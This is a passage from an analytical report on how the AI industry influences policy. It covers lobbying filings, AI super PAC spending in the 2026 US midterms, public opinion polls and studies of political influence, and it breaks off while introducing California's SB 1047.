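Meeting lists give a better idea of who gets heard on AI specifically. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Industry had 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. Companies may get more meetings because officials favour them or because they ask more often, and the lists don't show which because they don't record refused requests.

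In Britain, the *Guardian* analysed two years of published records of ministers' meetings and reported in early 2026 that technology companies had met ministers more than once per working day on average. Child-safety groups had far fewer meetings. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since the government also buys from these companies and wants their investment. In these totals, a meeting with Microsoft about a hospital contract counts the same as one about testing frontier models.

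Unions have complained that they are shut out. Before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the TUC and more than 100 other organisations and experts signed an open letter saying that a few large companies dominated the event and the people most affected had little part in it. The TUC wanted to discuss work, but the summit was mainly about catastrophic risk, so companies had much more say in the discussion than organised workers, who had almost none.

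### Does the biggest spender win?

Large companies took opposite sides on chip exports, so their lobbying spending can be compared with the outcome. Nvidia wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China, while Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American buyers first. In December 2025 Congress left the bill out of its annual defence act, and Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before. The spending figures below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) and, for Anthropic, LegiList.

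| Rank by spending | Company | All federal lobbying, 2025 | Result on chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon | $17.89 million | Lost |
| 2 | Microsoft | $9.36 million | Lost |
| 3 | Nvidia | $4.9 million | Mostly won |
| 4 | Anthropic | $3.1 million | Lost |

The three losers spent about six times as much as the winner. Meta spent more than any of them, $26.29 million, and listed chip exports among its subjects, but filings don't include a company's position, so the records don't show whether Meta won or lost. The change in policy on China rewarded the smallest of the five spenders listed in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, though the article cites it as a reward for the big spenders.

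A weakness of this comparison is that it uses total budgets. Amazon probably cared far more about other issues than about the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia cared most about exports. Ranking companies by growth in spending would put Nvidia much higher, because its budget was seven times as large as in 2024. But the timing doesn't suggest that this increase led to the policy. Nvidia spent only $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The administration had already agreed in mid-July, two weeks into the third quarter, to let Nvidia resume sales of an earlier chip.

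In a second case, Minkin reported that the largest technology companies strongly backed the attempt at preemption in the summer of 2025, during a half-year of record spending, but it failed. The companies may still have had some influence, since the proposal might never have reached the Senate without their support.

A weak match between spending and results doesn't prove that lobbying fails, because companies spend more when they are in trouble, and this can hide lobbying's effect. In an invented example, two companies each face a different rule that would cost that company $15 million, and every $1 million a company spends on lobbying halves the chance that the government adopts the rule it faces.

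- The first company's rule has an 80 per cent chance of adoption. The company spends $3 million, which brings the chance down to 10 per cent. It stops there because a fourth million would cut the chance by only five points, which is worth $750,000.
- The second company's rule has a 20 per cent chance of adoption. The company spends $1 million and stops at 10 per cent for the same reason.

To measure the effect of lobbying, a researcher would need to know how likely each rule was before the lobbying began, and no filing contains that. Even if lobbying works extremely well, a company that spends three times as much as another could end up equally likely to lose, because the rule it opposed was more likely to pass at the outset. Comparing the two companies' spending would then wrongly suggest that money made no difference.

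Anthropic's record in 2026 fits this pattern. In the first quarter, during a dispute with the Pentagon, it lobbied on military procurement and acceptable use. In the second quarter it spent more than ever and met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Commerce Department still restricted its models in June, while OpenAI, which had spent much less, faced only a delay. Anthropic probably spent heavily because its relations with the administration were already bad, so the figures are weak evidence that lobbying made things worse.

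### What the filings leave out

The most basic gap in the records is that a company reports one total for all its lobbying. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million for the first quarter and listed 16 subjects under the heading of the computer industry, including health care and the Census Bureau's budget. Three concern export controls, and another, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover testing, licensing or almost any other AI policy. The filing therefore doesn't show whether the company spent most of the money on measures against catastrophic risk or hardly any. It also names the House, the Senate and the White House, but not the people the lobbyists met there.

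Federal filings don't cover lobbying in the states, where much of American frontier policy is made. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills on catastrophic risk in Illinois, as Munis reported. The bill OpenAI backed would have shielded frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, including some that killed 100 people or more. Anthropic's preferred bill would have required published safety plans and a system for reporting incidents.

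Much paid advice also falls outside lobbying disclosure law. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to plan its messages on AI. Bloomberg Government found that the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. Public relations, advertising and research can support a lobbying campaign without appearing in its reported cost. Election spending is recorded separately.

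Most chief executives don't register as lobbyists because they rarely spend a fifth of their time lobbying. A call to the president from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would add almost nothing to the company's reported spending, though it might matter more than a year of meetings with congressional staff. According to Issue One, the Trump administration gave advisory positions to Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. What they say in an official advisory committee doesn't legally count as lobbying. Issue One presents the appointments as a return on the companies' money. That may be right, but a president who wanted advice on AI would have reason to consult some of these people even if their companies had never hired a lobbyist.

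The filings show some staff moving out of government. Anthropic's first-quarter report named seven lobbyists, including three new ones who had all worked in government. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Another was deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026, the first month the report covers. Such people know how an office makes decisions and whom to call. But the forms don't cover former officials who advise a company without lobbying, or people who move from industry into government. Britain's register would omit nearly all of these people. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, subject to a temporary ban on lobbying the government for them.

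Donors can also influence policy by paying for research. American think tanks don't have to name their donors, and a report that never mentions a bill isn't lobbying. In Britain, a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* found that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged more than £250 million to the Tony Blair Institute, which urges governments to adopt AI quickly. Donors worried about catastrophic risk do this too. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI safety, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Both donors mostly supported people who already agreed with them, so it is hard to say how much difference either made.

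Promised investment may be the largest source of influence that lobbying registers omit. In September 2025 Microsoft said that it would invest $30 billion in Britain over four years, more than 3,000 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the United States that year. Even if Microsoft attached no condition, ministers could see that a strict AI law might put some of the money at risk. This is structural power in Dür's sense. Ministers can easily overestimate this power, however, because companies have an interest in announcing large sums and may include projects they had already planned.

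## Campaign money and the 2026 US midterm elections

Companies and their executives can also try to change who holds office. In the United States they do this largely through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Lobbying filings don't show which side a company took, but super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidate each payment supported or opposed, so their spending is easier to compare with results than lobbying is.

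### The Fairshake model

The AI industry took its approach from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules, and supported allies and possible allies in both parties (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races (Americans for Financial Reform, *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*). Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026).

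A fund like this can influence legislators it never attacks. In a simple version, a legislator drops a bill that the industry dislikes if

q × a > b

where q is the chance that the fund attacks the bill's supporters, a is how far an attack would lower a supporter's chance of re-election, and b is how far supporting the bill would raise it. If q is 10 per cent and a is 20 percentage points, the threat costs 2 points, so a legislator who would gain only 1 point from the bill drops it. If a prominent target then survives an attack and other legislators lower their estimate of a to 5 points, the threat costs half a point and they support the bill. A few conspicuous races therefore matter far more to such a fund than the seats themselves.

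Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending, but it might have passed anyway because President Trump also favoured the industry.

### The two AI networks

Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The network spends through Think Big in Democratic contests and American Mission in Republican ones. It shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence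 network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs have reported only about $81 million to the FEC. Some of the difference may belong to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Its rival, Public First, also has an arm for each party, called Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. By August, Anthropic had given $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, and Amodei had given $1 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money must not be spent on elections, but the network can spend it on public education, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors either, although it advocates more transparency from AI companies.

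The networks disagree mainly about preemption. Leading the Future wants a single national framework, while Public First wants to keep the state laws unless Congress passes a comprehensive law. Their positions are closer than their advertisements suggest. CNBC reported that Leading the Future supports the weaker version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed, which requires developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Preemption would weaken transparency and incident reporting unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the state rules they replaced.

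### New York's 12th District

The networks' biggest fight was over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former employee of the data company Palantir, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and pushed for the stronger version. He entered the primary in October 2025, and Leading the Future soon began attacking him. By February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First responded with an initial $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

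Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. But Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and no significant money from either AI network. On election night he told Anthropic and OpenAI that he would not take his cues from them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

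Published totals for the race range from $21 million to over $40 million, mostly because they count different groups. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two networks. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) puts the two networks at more than $23 million and all AI and tech groups at more than $29 million. The total of over $40 million, from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), covers all outside money.

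| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | The two AI networks | Sledge |
| More than $23 million | The two AI networks | WYSU |
| $27 million | The networks and other AI groups, such as one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen | Rogelberg |
| More than $29 million | All AI and tech groups | WYSU |
| More than $40 million | All outside groups | Sataua |

The first two figures should match, but they differ by about $2 million. The sources agree that Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores but disagree about how much Jobs and Democracy PAC spent to support him. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks this spending, counts $13.2 million, which brings the total close to Sledge's. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) counts $15.03 million, which implies a total of about $23.2 million.

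Duplicate entries may explain the gap. Super PACs must report large payments quickly during a campaign, and they often amend the reports afterwards. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists a payment of $294,142 for digital advertising six times between 15 and 17 June. If all six entries describe one purchase, counting it once removes almost $1.5 million from the total. They could also be six separate purchases, which would make the higher total more accurate.

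On either count, Public First's side spent more than Leading the Future's and still lost. Its money came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent only $3.9 million by 10 June, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), so at least $9 million arrived in the last two weeks.

Leading the Future wanted Bores defeated and he was, but the result was not decisive on policy because the seat went to someone with much the same views on AI. The group's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so, and Bores might have risen anyway as voters got to know the candidates. Still, the attacks made a state law on incident reporting famous, which was a mistake if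 Culpepper is right that business does best when voters aren't paying attention.

The race could still have frightened other politicians. Lasher had also sponsored the act but faced no such attack, so a cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for AI regulation but not to lead the campaign for it. In Utah that same week, however, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and attacking AI super PACs during his campaign.

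### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of it went on primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

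Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in South Carolina in July. Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. One attack advertisement claimed that data centres were bankrolling Graham's campaign (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Andrews won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

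On the same day, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Leading the Future may have held back because it feared that its support would hurt candidates. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If that was the reason, voters were influencing the donors. But safe seats were also part of the Fairshake model from the beginning, so caution is not the only possible explanation.

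Most Republicans backed by either network lost. In Alabama's 2nd District, Public First spent $960,000 on the Republican, Rhett Marques, in his primary, but he lost in November. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican. Voters who wanted to punish the side that favours light regulation would have voted for the Republican in both races, so party seems to explain these results better than AI policy does.

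### Why win rates mislead

By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. Both networks mostly backed candidates who were likely to win without their help.

Fairshake's results in 2026 show how much this matters. Its spokesman claimed that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be:

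- In races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, it won 74 out of 74.
- In competitive races, it won 10 out of 18.

If the money had no effect and each competitive race was a coin toss, Fairshake would expect to win the 74 uncompetitive races and 9 of the 18 competitive ones. That is 83 of these 92 races, or 90 per cent, almost exactly the win rate it claimed as evidence of success. It won 10 of the competitive races, but 18 races are too few to prove that the money did nothing, since a fund that raised its candidates' chances from 50 to 60 per cent would expect to win about 11. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. That included most of the $64 million that the crypto industry spent in Ohio in a failed attempt to keep Brown from returning to the Senate.

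Counting losses can mislead just as much. The morning after the election, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. All nine losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Republicans were losing across the country. The total also combines groups that disagree with each other. One of the three wins was Manny Rutinel's in Colorado, where Public First had spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. Leading the Future is unlikely to have counted that as a win of its own.

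The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret because they seldom mentioned AI. Exceptions included an early attack on Bores that warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. A voter who chooses a candidate after seeing an advertisement about immigration or the cost of living has not expressed a view on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the committees also had generic names that didn't reveal their links to the industry.

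### Isolating the effect of the money

A better test would compare the change in the vote where the networks spent money with the change in similar races where they didn't:

effect = (change in funded races) − (change in similar unfunded races)

Comparing South Carolina with Kansas gives a rough idea of the effect of AI groups' spending, which was $4.8 million on Darline Graham and only $81,000 on Roger Marshall. Lindsey Graham won South Carolina by about 10 percentage points in 2020, and Darline Graham lost it by 4.4, a shift of nearly 15 points against the Republicans. Marshall won Kansas by about 11 points in 2020 and lost in 2026, a shift of more than 11 points. Measured against Kansas, Darline Graham did at most about 3 points worse than expected, and may not have done worse at all. The $4.8 million did not prevent her defeat, but most of the shift against her would probably have happened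 without it.

Two states are far too few to support a conclusion, and these two also differ in that Marshall was an elected senator, while Graham had held her seat for four months. A larger comparison would still have to account for how the networks choose their races. As with lobbying, their money will look less effective than it is when they spend it on allies in trouble, and more effective than it is when they spend it on likely winners.

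The cleanest solution would be for a network to pick 20 of 40 close races at random and spend only in those. A donor who wants to win has little reason to leave half of its allies without help, but it could randomise which towns see the advertisements within each race. Researchers could also compare neighbouring counties that receive television from different cities, if a super PAC bought airtime in only one of those cities.

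Measuring fear among politicians would require a different method from these, comparing how often legislators sponsored AI bills before and after the attacks on Bores. If the attacks worked as a threat, sponsorship should have fallen more among legislators who soon faced a primary than among those who didn't.

### What voters were rejecting

The ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views than the candidate results, because voters could oppose a data centre without changing party. A general swing to the Democrats can hardly explain 40 results out of 41. However, measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the places that voted are not a fair sample of the country.

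Local complaints about data centres are usually about bills, water and noise, which don't depend on whether the models inside are dangerous. Andrews said South Carolinians had talked to her about data centres, living costs, a war and health care. Two organisers from the campaign group Make the Road Action said in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, that voters on the doorstep kept bringing up utility bills, job losses and the use of technology in immigration enforcement. It is striking that AI catastrophe was not among the main complaints they reported, because their group opposes the technology companies and had reason to report anger at them. The organisers did say that fears about AI safety, jobs and household costs helped Will Lawrence win a House seat in Michigan.

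Even anger about data centres didn't decide every race. Karianne Lisonbee ran against Representative Blake Moore in a Republican primary in Utah and made his position on a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore won without directly opposing the project, though he asked for local people to have a say over water and other resources.

Voters who reject a data centre may well support government testing of frontier models, but they haven't voted on it, and in the early summer AI still ranked low among the issues they considered important. The election may indirectly help risk-reducing measures by bringing in legislators who have no obligations to the AI companies and would benefit from opposing them. But legislators can also satisfy these voters by making data centre operators pay for the electricity they use. That would address the complaint about bills, but the companies could keep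 training the same models without additional testing.

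## Opinion surveys, influence studies and experiments

Pollsters have asked Americans questions about AI regulation that were not on the midterm ballots, and large majorities want more control over AI. Whether politicians have to respond depends on how many people would change their vote over the issue, and on how much ordinary people's preferences influence policy at all.

### What Americans want

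Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. It found that 86 per cent supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were opposed. When asked about pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Seventy-three per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

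Other polls from the same weeks had similar results. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In early October, Navigator Research found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its results are no more favourable to regulation than Quinnipiac's.

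Support for any policy depends heavily on how the question is asked. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a Harvard and Harris survey in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33 per cent included a new federal agency, and 48 per cent chose independent experts. The word "bipartisan" and the lack of competing options may have raised support in the Harris survey. Quinnipiac's question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, a slowdown in AI. But that drawback is abstract, and support might be lower if the question mentioned falling share prices or Chinese competitors.

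The polls are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than their headlines suggest. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Navigator found that 44 per cent put "safety and security" among their top two worries, but that category combined scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the figure does not show how many people were worried about each.

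### How much it weighs with voters

AI is becoming a higher priority for Americans, from a low base. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, but 61 per cent still chose inflation and the cost of living.

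AI scored higher in a separate AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, probably because respondents were not limited to five issues. In that survey, 35 per cent named AI among the most important issues for their vote, while 85 per cent named the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

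Data centres look more important in exit polls, but people can honestly call an issue a major factor and still vote as they always have. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most Republicans who voted did not want one in their area, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

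What a politician needs to know is how many votes each side would actually move. Let F be the share of voters who favour a measure and A the share who oppose it, and let s_F and s_A be the chances that a member of each group would switch their vote over it. Supporting the measure wins votes only if

F × s_F > A × s_A

In Navigator's poll, 66 per cent were in favour and 12 per cent against, so the opponents cancel out the supporters if they are five and a half times as likely to switch. That is quite possible if the opponents include people whose jobs depend on AI and most supporters have thought little about it. None of these polls measures s_F or s_A.

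Voters worried about AI also have no clear choice of party. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Both parties therefore have an opportunity to gain support on the issue, but neither has yet lost much by ignoring it.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The British public is also wary. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. An older survey, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted with about 3,500 respondents in late 2024, is more useful on policy. In that survey, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. It also found that 88 per cent thought it important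 that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful AI product, a power most frontier developers have resisted. The survey doesn't show how many Britons would vote for a party because it promised such a power.

EU-wide polling has concentrated on AI at work. In spring 2024 a Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people found that 84 per cent thought AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. This finding supports the unions' programme more than it supports frontier testing. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Trust in the EU does not necessarily show demand for stricter regulation, since some Europeans may trust it because they think it has already done enough.

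In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Part of the gap may be real, since many Chinese people have seen technology and incomes improve together. But Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Foreign organisations also need official approval and a licensed Chinese partner to conduct social surveys there, which limits what they can ask.

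People may also hide their views, which researchers can detect with a list experiment. They give a random half of respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates support for the sensitive statement without anyone revealing their own answer. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used this method and found support for the Communist Party of between 50 and 70 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent when respondents were asked directly. Most questions about AI are less dangerous to answer than questions about the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. It is likely to be larger for the question that matters most here, whether the government is managing AI safely.

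### Legislators and the parties

Surveys of politicians are rarer and much smaller. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey emailed to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, which 129 offices in 44 states completed. The survey found broad support for AI policy in both parties, including for some kinds of regulation that might have been expected to divide them. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in most respects, but had slightly more Republicans. Those who answered were probably more interested in AI than the 98 per cent who didn't, and all of them answered before ChatGPT was released.

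*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight, and Republican officials moved to majority support between the two waves. The officials who answered these surveys therefore seem to want roughly what the public wants, but that may not hold for members of Congress, ministers or Chinese leaders, whom neither survey covered.

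Politicians may also not realise that the public shares their view. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron found that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than those constituents actually were. If the same is true of AI, some legislators may be avoiding regulation that their voters would welcome.

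Democrats and Republicans have begun to differ, more on how alarming AI is than on whether to regulate it. In late September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Navigator found a narrower gap on regulation, which 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) also reports distrust of Big Tech among supporters of both parties.

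Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. Advocates can choose the policy area, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For instance, advocates could present compulsory testing of frontier models as a national security measure, which Republicans might accept, or as consumer protection, where Republicans are more likely to suspect overregulation.

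Their evidence comes from the survey and four case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. All four concerned bills that became law. Excluding bills that died in partisan disputes makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. They also think the opportunity is shrinking as lobbying becomes better coordinated and legislators move from soft measures to binding ones. Most of the six risk-reducing measures are binding.

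### Whether majorities get their way

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined what happens to public preferences in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in policy, and checked whether the government had made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people with middle incomes (M) and among people richer than 90 per cent of Americans (R), and measured how a set of powerful interest groups lined up (G). They then estimated the effect of each on the chance of adoption while holding the other two constant:

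chance of adoption = a + b₁M + b₂R + b₃G

Middle-income people's preferences predicted policy when they were the only predictor in the model. When the model included all three predictors, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates were 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for the rich and 0.56 for interest groups. The estimate for middle-income people was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

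Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. The correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78, so the model's estimates of each group's influence depended on the minority of cases where they differed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

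The critics are right that this is weak evidence for rule by the rich. But Gilens and Page can reasonably answer that people don't have much power of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. The study is also observational. Rich people might follow politics more closely and come to favour whatever is likely to pass, in which case their opinions would predict policy without causing it.

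Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time. This less disputed result may be the study's most useful one for AI. The 86 per cent support for independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll is therefore no reason to expect such a law soon. The study's findings suggest that measures dividing the public by income would face more trouble. Limits on training could be such a measure, because the rich own most of the shares that would lose value.

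### Experiments with legislators

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes by assigning treatments at random. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports one on money and access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that the visitors were constituents.

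The member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to take part in 2.4 per cent of meetings when the office expected ordinary constituents, and in 12.5 per cent when it expected donors. What each office was told was randomly chosen, so it almost certainly caused the difference, though both percentages rest on only a few meetings. The experiment shows that donors get better access, but it didn't measure whether anyone voted differently after a meeting. It also concerned local donors, and the chief executive of a large company may be able to get a meeting without having donated.

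Kaylyn Schiff and Daniel Schiff tested ways to draw legislators' attention to AI policy in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with The Future Society, a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 state legislators. Some received expert information about AI, some received a story about a person affected by it, and a control group received only an introduction to the think tank. They then counted how many legislators followed links to further material or signed up for an online seminar.

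The email with expert information and the email with a story each raised engagement by roughly 30 per cent or more compared with the control email, and the two did about equally well. Engagement was rare, so the absolute increases were small. If 3 in 100 legislators normally clicked on a link, for example, about 4 in 100 would click after reading one of these emails. The result is still encouraging for groups that can't afford many lobbyists, since a good story costs little. But a legislator who clicks on a link won't necessarily vote as the group hopes, and a state legislator who is curious about AI in general may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

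### Interviews and legal texts

Experiments can't easily test how the largest companies influence policy, because researchers can't randomly assign influence to companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), followed by advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10), managing the information that officials receive (9), and influence through social status and through the media (7 each).

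The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much it changed policy. Experts who read the same articles and attend the same meetings may repeat the same impressions. The interviews are useful as early evidence for deciding what to investigate, and agenda-setting is the form of influence that lobbying totals and recorded votes are most likely to miss. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others, whereas Stigler expected burdensome rules.

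Comparing what lobbyists asked for with the final text of a rule comes closer to measuring their influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) made this comparison for more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. Officials tended to change the rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. The rules date from 1994 to 2001 and do not concern AI.

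*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith 2024) analysed responses to the European Commission's consultations on the AI Act. Every type of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses wanted looser rules than others did, and the gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries. The study does not show whether these groups got what they wanted.

A fuller study would check whether the final law met each demand. It would also check whether similar provisions changed when nobody had lobbied on them, to allow for changes that officials were already planning.

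## United States: Congress and the states

Legislators who want AI safety standards have to decide whether the federal government or the states should set them. Technology companies mostly want a single set of federal rules, while state politicians, child-safety groups, unions and musicians have defended the states' power to write their own. The dispute affects catastrophic risk because only states have passed laws written specifically for that risk.

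### California and New York

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses of the legislature comfortably in August 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors every year. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union and Elon Musk supported it. Its opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California.

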